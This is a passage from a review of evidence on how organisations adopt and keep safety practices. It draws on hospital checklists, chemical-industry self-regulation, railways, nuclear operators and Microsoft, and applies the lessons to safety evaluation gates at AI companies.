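Baron and colleagues attributed this growth chiefly to the federal government, which was trying to find enough workers for war production and to stop employers from poaching them. Its agencies sometimes imposed a model on an industry. In April 1941 a government committee brought together managers and unions from the Pacific shipyards, who agreed common guidelines on wages, hours, shifts and apprentice training. In 1943 the War Labor Board, which settled disputes between unions and employers, ordered aircraft companies in southern California to evaluate their jobs and set wages systematically.

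More often the agencies demanded information that a firm could hardly supply without a personnel department. By November 1943 there were 78 local plans for controlling the movement of labour, under which workers generally needed a certificate to change jobs. From mid-1944 regional officials could cap the number of workers at an establishment. A firm that wanted more had to justify its needs against those of every other employer, using tables of its jobs and skills. The government supplied a free system for classifying jobs, which made compliance cheaper. Firms without a personnel department soon had reasons to set one up.

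Two other possible explanations are that firms had grown too large to do without formal procedures and that they were losing too many workers. Size alone explains little, because many firms were already very large before the war and had not adopted these procedures. Among firms with at least 5,000 employees, 30 per cent used job evaluation in 1939 and 75 per cent in 1946. Labour turnover is a more plausible explanation. The number of workers leaving their jobs each month more than doubled, from 3.1 per 100 in 1939 to 7.3 in 1943. But shipbuilding and glass, which had some of the highest turnover, made little use of exit interviews and similar ways of keeping staff.

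Time and motion studies, in which an observer times each step of a job, are the most useful comparison. They were spreading faster than personnel departments before 1939, then largely stopped spreading. Government reporting rules gave firms no special reason to adopt them. If the war had made managers keener on modern methods in general, or quicker to copy one another, these studies would probably have spread too. A general enthusiasm for modern methods or for copying other firms is therefore an unlikely explanation for the wartime jump. The comparison can't rule out every other cause, since labour shortages also gave firms a reason to keep workers happy, and workers often disliked being timed.

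The years after 1945 matter more for persistence. Firms had dismantled many personnel departments after the First World War, and personnel managers feared it would happen again, but this time the departments lasted. The share of firms with a central personnel department rose from 63 per cent in 1946 to 79 per cent in 1953, and from 30 to 45 per cent among smaller firms. To protect their departments, personnel managers offered to help with returning veterans, then claimed expertise in measuring productivity and dealing with unions, and built up professional journals and associations. The number of people working in personnel and labour relations grew from fewer than 30,000 in 1946 to 93,000 by 1960.

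Some of the government's reporting requirements also stayed in force, so a firm that closed its personnel department would still have needed someone to do the paperwork. The survival of the departments therefore doesn't show that a practice will outlast the pressure that created it. It is consistent with the state speeding up adoption and the people hired as a result then lobbying to keep their work. Baron and colleagues conceded that the war may only have hastened a trend towards bureaucracy that was under way before 1939, though hastening is the relevant effect for a study of speed.

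The data have limits. The Conference Board published its results by industry, so Baron and colleagues could not follow individual firms from one survey to the next or see whether the firms under the heaviest government pressure changed first. Only 29 per cent of the firms surveyed in 1946 replied, and those were probably the more progressive ones. A firm that reported having job evaluation might have used it for every pay decision or for none.

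Baron and colleagues also checked Tolbert and Zucker's claim that local needs matter mainly when a practice starts to spread. Across manufacturing industries, the rank correlation between average firm size and the use of personnel departments fell from 0.48 in 1935 to 0.33 in 1939 and 0.21 in 1946. For job evaluation, it fell from 0.41 to 0.35 to 0.08. These declines are consistent with the claim, but there were only 15 to 17 industries, and more than half the decline for personnel departments came before 1939, when the practice was hardly spreading.

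### Early and late adopters in hospitals

The studies of cities and wartime firms recorded whether an organisation had a practice, while *Customization or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) examined what form the practice took. It studied total quality management, a set of methods from manufacturing in which teams of staff use data to find and remove the causes of errors. American hospitals took it up in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Using a survey and archival records on more than 2,700 hospitals, the researchers measured how closely each hospital's programme followed the standard version, and related this to when the hospital had adopted the programme and how the hospital fared afterwards.

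Hospitals that adopted the methods early tended to tailor them to their own circumstances and became more efficient, while later adopters tended to take the standard package and gained legitimacy instead. Early on, hospitals with many links to others seem to have used what they learned to tailor their programmes, but later such links were associated with greater conformity.

This is about as close as the statistical literature comes to separating two kinds of imitation. A hospital can study another's experience and work out what would suit its own wards, or it can copy the outward form because everyone now expects it. Counting adoptions does not distinguish between the two. For evaluation gates, the finding suggests that the tenth company to publish one will probably have a document closer to the standard model than the first company's, and may get less protection from it.

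Hospitals that adopted early may have gained because they were already better managed, not because they tailored their programmes. Late adopters had also had less time to adjust their programmes by the time of the survey. A hospital that copies the standard version in its first year and alters it in its third would be classed as a conformist or an innovator depending on when it was surveyed. Following the same hospitals for several more years would help to settle this. The researchers also measured efficiency and legitimacy, not harm to patients, so the study does not directly show whether a copied safety practice prevents accidents.

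### Members and non-members of Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The association made commitment to the programme a condition of membership, so adoption was quick.

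*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members then behaved differently from other chemical firms, given that the association did little to punish members who ignored the codes. King and Lenox used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, in which plants report the chemicals they release, and weighted each release by its toxicity. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, and followed the differences from before the programme began until the mid-1990s.

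Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme. Because this would make a simple comparison of members and non-members misleading, King and Lenox compared their rates of improvement. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some estimates they improved more slowly.

King and Lenox's explanation is that a programme without penalties attracts firms that need a better reputation. A heavily polluting firm that joins shares in the cleaner members' good name, whether or not it spends anything on reducing its pollution. Responsible Care had many of the things that DiMaggio and Powell would expect to produce conformity, including a powerful association, a recent disaster and regular meetings of managers from rival firms, but these were not enough to speed up measurable results. The nuclear power industry's self-regulation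 programme, by contrast, was backed by a government regulator.

One objection to this result is that the plants reported their own releases, so a member that began reporting more honestly would appear to pollute more. Another is that the codes also covered accidents and emergency response, which a measure of toxic releases captures poorly. The hardest objection to dismiss is that non-members may have copied members, because any comparison between adopters and their neighbours will understate the effect of a practice that spreads by imitation. But copying doesn't easily explain why members did worse. For anyone counting safety frameworks at AI companies, the study is a warning that near-universal adoption, even after a catastrophe, can leave members' conduct no better than non-members'.

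### Copying in a race between AI developers

The practices in all four studies placed a manageable burden on the organisations that adopted them. An evaluation gate, however, may make a company lose its lead over a rival. In *Network Diversity Promotes Safety Adoption in Swift Artificial Intelligence Development*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues model this situation, extending earlier work by Han and colleagues (2020). Their model is a computer simulation of an idealised race and contains no data on real companies.

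In the model, developers must complete W steps to win a prize, B. At each step a developer can follow safety precautions or ignore them. Precautions cost money and slow the developer down. Whoever finishes first takes the prize, and those who finish together share it. A disaster may then wipe out all the gains of the developers who took the risk, and it is more likely the more often the winners skipped precautions. Developers then compare results and tend to copy those who did better.

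A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how copying works. The prize is 100, and the step-by-step costs are small enough to ignore. Two safe developers finish together and get 50 each. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one, who gets nothing. If the chance of disaster is 30 per cent, the unsafe winner can expect 70, and two unsafe developers can expect 35 each. An unsafe developer therefore does better than a safe one against either kind of rival, expecting 70 rather than 50 against a safe rival and 35 rather than nothing against an unsafe one. Copying the more successful developers spreads unsafe conduct until everyone expects 35, although each would have got 50 if all had stayed safe.

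Imitation spreads whichever conduct has been earning more, safe or unsafe. At an 80 per cent chance of disaster, the outcome therefore depends on what share of developers are safe at the start. An unsafe developer now expects 20 against a safe rival and 10 against an unsafe one. If more than a quarter of developers are safe, safe conduct earns more on average and copying spreads it. Below a quarter, safe developers lose so many races that copying drives them out. If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent or less, safe conduct cannot spread in this simplified race, whatever the starting share.

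The full model adds the cost of precautions, the speed gained by ignoring them and a chance that others detect unsafe developers. Cimpeanu and colleagues found a similar range of conditions in short races, where W is low. There, safe development is better collectively, but developers left to themselves settle on unsafe development, so regulation may be needed. When the risk is higher, developers adopt safe development without regulation. When the risk is low enough, fast development is better for everyone, and developers choose it.

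They then varied who interacts with whom. The results were almost the same whether every developer dealt with every other or only with four neighbours on a grid. Safe development was more common in networks where a few developers have very many connections and most have few. Regulation was needed under a narrower range of conditions in these networks, which still included some short races, while long races needed very little. One plausible reason is that a well-connected developer serves as an example to many others, so a few safe developers in central positions can influence a whole network.

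The simulated developers copy each other's conduct, but real AI companies usually see only part of what their rivals do. A company can read a rival's published framework and see when its model came out, but usually cannot see whether the tests delayed the launch or what the executives did with the results. Disasters are also rare enough that most companies that skip a precaution will avoid one for a while, and others will see their success long before they see the risk. Companies that imitate what they can observe may therefore copy their rivals' haste as well as their policies.

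## Trials and matched comparisons of safety routines in hospitals

Hospitals provide evidence that city governments and chemical plants could not. Over the past two decades, researchers have introduced much the same written safety routines in hundreds of hospitals, in some places with months of coaching and in others by government order. They then counted how often staff followed the routines and how many patients came to harm. Comparing these cases helps to separate the effect of a document from the effect of the effort put into introducing it, and gives some information about how long a routine takes to become embedded.

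### One checklist, three results

In June 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) launched a campaign for safer surgery that included a 19-item checklist. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm who the patient is, check that any antibiotics were given within the last hour, and introduce themselves by name and role.

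Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, from Toronto and Seattle to a rural district hospital in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before its introduction and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with any major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. The share who received all six of the basic safety steps that the researchers tracked rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent.

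The hospitals each took between a week and a month to introduce the checklist, in no more than four operating rooms. Each hospital had a local investigator to lead the work, management support and a full-time data collector. Data collection resumed in the first week of use, so the study shows how quickly a well-supported team can start a routine, but not whether the team keeps it up. There were no comparison hospitals, so any other improvements during those months would have made the checklist look more effective.

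Governments adopted the checklist without waiting for stronger evidence. The United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines already had nationwide checklist programmes when the results came out in January 2009, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* reports that England's patient safety agency required every hospital in England and Wales to use the checklist by February 2010. This deadline fell 20 months after the WHO launch, far sooner than the average that Balas and Boren calculated for medical findings.

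Ontario's government also pressed its hospitals to adopt the checklist, and from July 2010 required them to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* puts the number of patients at more than 100,000 in each period. Most hospitals reported almost perfect compliance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but chance could explain both changes.

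Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, used a stronger design, a stepped-wedge trial, in two Norwegian hospitals. In such a trial, every group starts without the new practice, and the groups adopt it one after another in random order. Those still waiting serve as a comparison, so a general improvement in care should show up among them too. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist in this way over about ten months. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, a difference that chance could explain.

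| Study | Design | Use of the checklist | Complications, before and after | Deaths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, eight hospitals | All six tracked steps for 56.7% of patients | 11.0% and 7.0% | 1.5% and 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | Nearly complete, as reported by the hospitals | 3.86% and 3.82% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
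| Haugen and colleagues | Stepped-wedge randomised trial, two hospitals | Incomplete | 19.9% and 11.5% | 1.6% and 1.0% |

The hospitals that reported the best compliance had the smallest improvement. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that staff there had probably not really used the checklist. A hospital that must publish its compliance rate has a reason to tick every box, and ticking takes less effort than getting a surgeon to stop and listen. This would be decoupling of the kind Meyer and Rowan described. Leape's explanation is plausible, and *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, an observational study, found that use also fell short in hospitals there that had adopted the checklist. But Urbach and colleagues had no observers in Ontario's operating rooms, so nobody knows how large the gap between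 reported and actual use was in Ontario.

Other differences could also explain Ontario's result. Its patients were at lower risk to begin with, so a checklist had less to prevent. In the study by Haynes and colleagues, the death rate in the four hospitals in rich countries fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance. Three months may have been too short for Ontario's teams to learn the routine, although the eight pilot hospitals improved in about the same time. The pilot result may have been partly due to luck or a wider trend. Randomisation makes that objection weaker for Norway, but the trial randomised only five specialties, and their staff knew when they had switched.

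Results can be mixed even within one programme. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, includes an American programme that added team training, coaching and monitoring. Wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent, while deaths and wound infections in six other specialties showed no clear change. With that many comparisons, one good result could be due to chance.

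Staff attitudes seem to change more slowly than use of the checklist did. At Haukeland University Hospital, one of the two hospitals in the Norwegian trial, researchers surveyed staff in 2009, 2010 and 2017, during a period when the hospital also ran a broader safety programme. *Use of the Hospital Survey of Patient Safety Culture in Norwegian Hospitals* reports that staff ratings of hospital managers' support for safety rose the most, from 2.83 to 3.15 on a five-point scale over the eight years.

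### Infections in Michigan and England

A central line is a thin tube that doctors insert into a large vein to deliver drugs. It can also let bacteria into the blood. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Michigan's hospital association set out to reduce the resulting infections in intensive care units across the state. They asked doctors to do five things: wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, cover the patient with sterile drapes, prefer a vein below the collarbone and remove lines the patient no longer needs.

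*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) summarises the results that Pronovost and colleagues published in 2006. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of central-line use to 2.3 after three months and 1.4 after 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units were reporting no infections by then. The improvement lasted through another 18 months of follow-up, which makes Michigan one of the few cases with good evidence of persistence. However, the three-month figure seems to leave out about five months of coaching that the units had before a two-day workshop launched the new practices.

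The units reported their own infections and could have undercounted them. Deaths are much harder to undercount, and a later study found that they also fell in the participating units compared with units elsewhere. The infection figures had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much rates would have fallen anyway.

England's attempt to repeat the programme, called Matching Michigan, could provide better evidence on that question. A government agency ran it from April 2009 to March 2011, and the chief executives of all 139 acute hospitals with intensive care units agreed to take part. The units joined in stages, but not in random order. In adult units, the average infection rate fell by 60 per cent, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 days of central-line use.

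Most of the improvement during the English programme may have come from a wider effort, as hospitals had been under pressure to reduce infections for several years. Rates fell no faster after units had their training than before it. Each group of adult units that joined later started at about the level the previous group had reached after training. Infections that patients had picked up before they entered intensive care, which the programme did not target, declined in parallel.

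The staged comparison could also understate what Matching Michigan achieved. The programme's materials were public from the start, and a unit waiting its turn could begin early, perhaps to avoid looking worse than its neighbours. If any did, the programme would have helped its own comparison group. Nobody collected reliable data on whether staff followed the five practices, so the figures cannot show whether the training failed to change behaviour or changed it in all units at once.

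Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) interviewed 98 staff and observed 19 units for *Explaining Matching Michigan* while the programme was still running. Seventeen of the units were in the programme, and in 11 of those, collecting infection data was the main or only response. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes in its summary of the study that only one unit truly transformed its practice, that staff saw the programme as a regulatory exercise imposed from above, and that hospitals differed widely in their earlier experience of such projects. Although hospital enrolment was full, the programme was thus little embedded in most of the units observed.

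England continued to count infections in critical care. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, it set up a body in 2011 to build a national monitoring system, but the system's first six years of results begin only in April 2017.

### What Michigan did besides the checklist

Dixon-Woods and colleagues give six reasons for the Michigan programme's success, most of them to do with how people organised. They call the popular account, which credits a simple checklist, a myth, and warn that hospitals that copy only the checklist will reproduce the programme's appearance but not its effects.

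Units joined partly because others had. Forty signed up in answer to a notice in the hospital association's newsletter. As word spread, the number grew to 103, with 85 per cent of the state's intensive care beds, and staying out became awkward. Joining was voluntary, but a hospital's chief executive had to sign a letter of commitment, and the unit had to name a team with a doctor, a nurse and an executive. The team's leader would spend about a tenth of their time on the project.

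After joining, the units became a community. Hundreds of people dialled in to weekly coaching calls, and up to 500 came to residential workshops every six months. The organisers added a cocktail hour and T-shirts listing every participating hospital. Over time the local teams took over most of the agenda and advised one another on matters such as handling colleagues who refused to cooperate. This produced normative pressure, because staff could now lose the good opinion of peers in other hospitals.

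The leaders also had to persuade doctors and nurses that infections were a problem they could solve, since many saw them as an unavoidable part of intensive care. They told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed that some units had far fewer infections than others. Dixon-Woods and colleagues compare the result to a professional movement led by intensive care clinicians whom their peers trusted.

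In each unit, a nurse watched the doctor insert the line, recorded whether the doctor followed the checklist, and was supposed to stop the procedure if the doctor did not. This reversed the usual order of authority. Some nurses feared that doctors would react angrily, and some doctors complained that they would look stupid. Senior doctors helped by publicly asking nurses to challenge them. Each unit wrote its own version of the checklist, which had to keep the five practices.

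Monthly infection figures kept up the pressure by showing each hospital its own rate alongside the anonymised rates of the others. Many units posted theirs on the wall. The programme had no legal power, but it had what Dixon-Woods and colleagues call "hard edges". If a unit failed to send its data, the programme's leaders telephoned the hospital's chief executive, and if that did not work, they asked the unit to leave. No unit left. Nurses could also telephone the leaders about a doctor who would not stop. No nurse ever did, but several said that threatening to call had worked.

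On this account, imitation helps to explain why units in Michigan joined, and mobilisation through calls, workshops, data and backing for nurses helps to explain why those units changed their practices.

This explanation deserves less confidence than the finding that infections fell. Two of its five authors, Christine Goeschel and Peter Pronovost, had led the programme. Nobody had done fieldwork in the units while it ran, so the team worked from the original plan, the leaders' recollections and general social science. People who know that a project succeeded tend to remember the parts that fit the success. With no failed programme for comparison, any prominent feature of the Michigan programme, such as the T-shirts, could be mistaken for a cause. The team acknowledges these limits and asks readers to treat the account as well-informed hypotheses.

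England provides a partial test of this explanation. It used much of the same technical material but relied on a government agency instead of a network led by clinicians. This time researchers observed units directly, and they found little change in most of them, as the explanation predicts. But England also started with lower infection rates and had already run several national campaigns, so the missing network is only one possible reason for the difference.

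### Surgeons' working hours

Katherine Kellogg's research on surgical training makes a stronger case for mobilisation, because she watched hospitals respond to the same reform before the outcome was known. In 2003 the body that accredits American medical training limited trainee doctors to 80 hours a week. Many trainee surgeons had been working well over 100. To meet the limit, hospitals arranged for trainees to hand their patients over to a night team and go home.

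*Operating Room* (Kellogg, 2009) describes 15 months of observation at two hospitals that introduced similar programmes for handing over patients, with their directors' support. Many surgeons thought that a good surgeon stays until the work is done, so a junior trainee who handed over a patient risked looking lazy to the senior trainees who judged them. Trainees came to use the programme at one hospital, but the old practice survived at the other.

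She attributes the difference to what she calls relational spaces. In the hospital that changed, reformers ranging from the most junior trainees to their supervisors could regularly meet face to face without defenders of the old system present. There they could find out who was on their side and work out how to divide the tasks, and then back one another when someone objected to a handover. Reformers at the other hospital also supported the change, but they had no such meetings that included everyone whose cooperation a handover needed. Kellogg's later book, *Challenging Operations* (2011), covers three hospitals, two of which failed to make the change.

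Both hospitals in the 2009 study had a mandate, support from the top and a written procedure, so none of these can explain why only one hospital changed. However, this matched comparison has very few cases, and the hospitals may have differed in ways that Kellogg did not notice. The study covers whether staff followed the reform, not whether it made patients safer.

### When the coaches leave

Unlike these studies, the BetterBirth trial shows what happens to a routine after its outside support ends. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, matched 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh into 60 pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to receive the programme. Coaches visited twice a week at first and about once a month by the end of eight months. They helped birth attendants use a checklist of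 essential practices and deal with any obstacles. The other facilities carried on as before.

Independent nurses watched births in 15 of the pairs two months after the programme began and again at 12 months, four months after the coaching stopped.

| Measure | Two months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Essential practices carried out, coached facilities | 73% | 62% |
| Essential practices carried out, other facilities | 42% | 44% |
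| Checklist used at admission, coached facilities | 56.8% | 17.4% |
| Checklist used within an hour after birth, coached facilities | 74.3% | 35.1% |

The coached facilities' lead shrank from 31 percentage points to 18, a little over half its original size. It was still falling when observations ended, and nobody knows where it settled. Use of the checklist declined faster than the practices on it. Semrau and colleagues suggest that staff may have run out of copies, lost enthusiasm or come to feel that they knew the items. If the last explanation is right, some of the practices had become routine without the checklist. Someone who inspected only the forms would have judged the programme less successful than it was, whereas the usual worry about decoupling is that paperwork overstates practice.

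Staff kept up some practices less well than others. They gave oxytocin, a drug that helps prevent heavy bleeding, soon after 79.5 per cent of births at two months and 53.9 per cent at 12 months. The routine did not become fully embedded, even though facilities received an average of 42 of the 43 planned coaching visits over eight months and each had at least one member of staff whose job was to carry on the coaching.

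The trial also followed more than 157,000 mothers and their babies for a week after birth. A death or serious complication occurred in 15.1 per cent of cases in the coached facilities and 15.3 per cent in the others. Better adherence made no detectable difference to harm. However, the data are compatible with anything from 17 per cent less harm to 18 per cent more, so they do not rule out the 15 per cent reduction the researchers had hoped for.

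Semrau and colleagues reject the conclusion that the practices are useless, because separate evidence supports each one. They think adherence may not have risen enough where it mattered most. For example, staff cleaned their hands properly in only 35 per cent of the coached births, and measured blood pressure more often without giving more magnesium sulphate, the drug for dangerously high readings. Facilities may also have lacked skills, supplies or a good place to refer difficult cases. More coaching might not have helped. In *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes*, Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020) found that more frequent coaching in the same trial was associated with better adherence, but not with better health.

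### From hospitals to AI companies

The problem of authority carries over best to AI companies. A safety tester who holds up a launch is in much the same position as a Michigan nurse who stops a doctor, and both need to know that somebody senior will support them. The Michigan nurses were given a telephone number outside the hospital, and a tester might need a similar contact, such as a board member or a regulator. BetterBirth also suggests that a company relying on consultants or a temporary task force to set up its gate should check the gate again some months after they have gone.

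The speed of adoption in hospitals does not carry over so easily to AI companies. An intensive care unit inserts central lines every week, so its staff soon get plenty of practice, and they can see from infection figures within months whether a routine is working. An AI company that releases a handful of large models a year gets much less practice and has hardly any severe accidents to count. Hospital staff also already knew that chlorhexidine prevents infections when they were asked to use it. The evidence that a given test of an AI model prevents disasters is much weaker, so a product manager who doubts the test has a better argument than a surgeon who refuses to wash their hands.

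Measuring the benefit would be harder still. BetterBirth's designers calculated that they needed about 172,000 births to detect a fall in harm from 60 to 51 cases per 1,000. Twenty AI companies each releasing eight models a year would take more than 1,000 years to reach that many releases, and severe accidents presumably occur in far fewer than six in 100 releases. Companies can count more common events, such as skipped tests or cases of misuse after release. These counts would show whether a gate operates, but BetterBirth is a reason not to assume that improving them means fewer serious accidents.

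Doctors and nurses belong to old professions with licences, shared training and colleagues who do the same job in other hospitals. Michigan's leaders could use those ties to build a movement. Safety testers at AI companies have no licensing body to back a refusal, and their counterparts elsewhere work for direct competitors. Some of Michigan's methods might work despite this competition. For example, an outside body could collect figures on late or skipped tests and show each company how it compares with the others without naming them, but the companies would first have to agree to share their figures.

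## Histories from other industries: how long adoption took and how long it lasted

Hospital researchers seldom tracked a safety routine for more than three years. Industrial histories cover decades, so they give a better idea of how long a whole industry takes to adopt a practice and whether it lasts. They are weaker evidence about causes, because each happened only once and has no comparison group. This section covers railways, genetics laboratories, nuclear power stations and Microsoft. In all four cases, organisations were free to act for some time before somebody organised or forced the change.

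### Couplers and air brakes on American railways

In the 1870s a railway worker usually joined two freight cars by standing between them as they met, guiding an iron link into a socket and dropping in a pin. To slow the train, other workers climbed along the roofs and turned a hand brake on each car. Better equipment already existed. In 1869 George Westinghouse patented an air brake that let the engineer brake the whole train from the locomotive, and in 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler that locked on impact.

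Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* reports that by 1880 American railways had fitted Westinghouse's automatic brake to 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, a small part of the national fleet. Freight cars were the main difficulty because they travelled over many companies' lines. A railway that bought a new coupler got little protection until other companies bought one that matched, and inventors had patented thousands of designs, many of them incompatible. In 1887 the Master Car Builders' Association, a body of railway engineers, chose Janney's type as the standard. Companies then knew which type to adopt, but each still had a reason to wait for the others to pay for it first.

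Coupling accidents killed about 430 railway workers in 1893 and injured more than 11,000. Lorenzo Coffin, a former railway commissioner from Iowa, had spent much of the 1880s campaigning for a safety law. The railway unions supported one, and President Benjamin Harrison asked Congress to pass it. Congress responded with the Safety Appliance Act (*An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*), which became law on 2 March 1893 and gave railways until 1 January 1898 to comply.

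The railways took longer. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* explains that regulators postponed the deadline to 1900 because railways could not afford to withdraw cars that lacked the equipment during a depression. The companies then asked for another year. On 21 December 1899, eleven days before the deadline, the Interstate Commerce Commission gave them seven months in *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time*.

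*This Day in Labor History* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2022) reports that the act set a penalty of $100 per violation and that railway work became safer even before the act took full effect. The act also strengthened injured workers' position in court, since a company could no longer argue that a worker hurt by unlawful equipment had accepted the risk.

On 5 August 1900, four days after the final deadline for fitting automatic couplers, a brakeman named Johnson had to couple a locomotive to a dining car in Utah. Past Paper Hero's *Johnson v. S. Pac. Co* recounts that both had automatic couplers, but of different makes that would not lock together. Johnson went between them and lost his hand. A federal appeals court sided with the railway, partly because each coupler worked with others of its own kind, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1904. A count of cars with automatic couplers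 would have included the dining car, although its coupler did not protect Johnson.

Air brakes took even longer to adopt. The 1893 act required trains to have enough braked cars for the engineer to control them, but set no minimum number. A second act in 1903 set the minimum at 50 per cent of the cars in a train, and the commission raised it to 75 per cent in 1905 and 85 per cent in 1910. Oversight also developed late. Railways had to report accidents from 1901, and the commission set up a division for safety appliances only in 1911.

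### Recombinant DNA research

Molecular biologists adopted safety practices much faster, and without an accident to prompt them. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford University joined DNA from different organisms, and a year later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria would copy such recombinant DNA. Some scientists feared that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire genes for a toxin or a tumour and escape from the laboratory. Microbiologists already had sealed cabinets and restricted rooms for dangerous germs, but nobody had decided which of the new experiments needed them.

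In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines. Laboratories appear to have observed this voluntary moratorium, though no inspectors were checking. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that would increase with the estimated risk. The NIH guidelines, issued in June 1976, set four levels of physical containment, required weakened bacteria for some experiments and prohibited others.

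The NIH was by far the largest funder of this research in America, and it made compliance a condition of its grants. Each institution needed a committee to review proposed experiments. Private companies could choose whether to follow the rules. Even grant holders did not always comply. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to clone the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier before the NIH had certified it. They later destroyed the clones.

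From 1978 the NIH repeatedly and openly relaxed its 1976 guidelines, as experiments failed to produce the feared hazards. The review committees remained, and the procedure for changing the rules kept working. Measuring persistence by the strictness of the 1976 rules would therefore wrongly suggest that the practice decayed within a few years.

The field had advantages that few industries share. It was small, its leading practitioners were the ones asking for restraint, and most American laboratories depended on one funder.

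### The nuclear operators' institute

American companies began generating electricity from nuclear reactors in December 1957. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history based on more than a hundred interviews, describes the industry's safety practices before the accident as appalling. A government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), regulated the plants, but operators had no thorough way of learning from one another's mistakes. Before the accident, staff at a similar plant in Ohio had dealt with a stuck valve like the one at Three Mile Island, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

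By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of its staff also came from the nuclear navy. INPO sends teams, which include employees of other utilities, to watch people work at a plant for about two weeks. The team reports to the utility's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant. At private meetings of the industry's chief executives, the heads of badly run plants had to face their peers. Poor grades could also raise a plant's insurance costs.

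Joining took nine months, but it took years for INPO's judgements to have much effect. In December 1984 its inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and called the problems long-standing, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The plant kept running until March 1987, when the NRC shut it down because operators were sleeping in the control room. In January 1988 INPO's president sent the owner's board a severe criticism of the company's management, and its two most senior executives soon left.

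The Peach Bottom case offers evidence both for and against INPO's effectiveness. INPO's inspectors noticed the decline more than two years before the shutdown, and its letter helped to remove executives, which few voluntary bodies could do. But INPO had not persuaded those executives to fix the plant, and it used its strongest pressure only after the government had acted. Rees presents the industry's transformation as a surprising success for self-regulation. The NRC was also tightening its rules throughout the 1980s, so a history of the whole industry cannot cleanly separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

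INPO was still active more than 46 years after the utilities founded it, when it and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). But at least one old problem returned during that time. Lochbaum (2018), in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, describes staff sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom again in 2007, and complains that the NRC treated this case much more leniently than the earlier one.

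### Microsoft's security programme

Microsoft's history is the closest of the four to the problem of an evaluation gate, because it concerns one software company that had to let security specialists delay its products. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) describes a small central team that offered product groups training, tools and advice. The team had first planned for two or three people to review all the code in Windows. Steve Lipner, who later led much of the company's security work, calls that plan completely naive in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*.

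In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's products and led some customers to reconsider using those products. That autumn the group building .NET, a set of programming tools, stopped development to train its engineers and search for security faults. Michael Howard describes how this pause and a meeting with Bill Gates preceded the company-wide change, in a collection of staff recollections that Microsoft published for the twentieth anniversary of its security programme. In January 2002 Gates told every employee by email to fix security problems rather than add features when they had to choose.

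Microsoft then did on a large scale what the .NET group had tried. Most of its developers took a month-long course in secure programming, during which work on Windows Server 2003 almost stopped, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). MCP Magazine's *Microsoft Exec* (2002) reported that a Microsoft finance executive put the cost at about $100 million, an estimate Lipner thought was probably too low. Everyone who had contributed code to Windows Server 2003 had to re-examine their code and sign a statement that it was secure.

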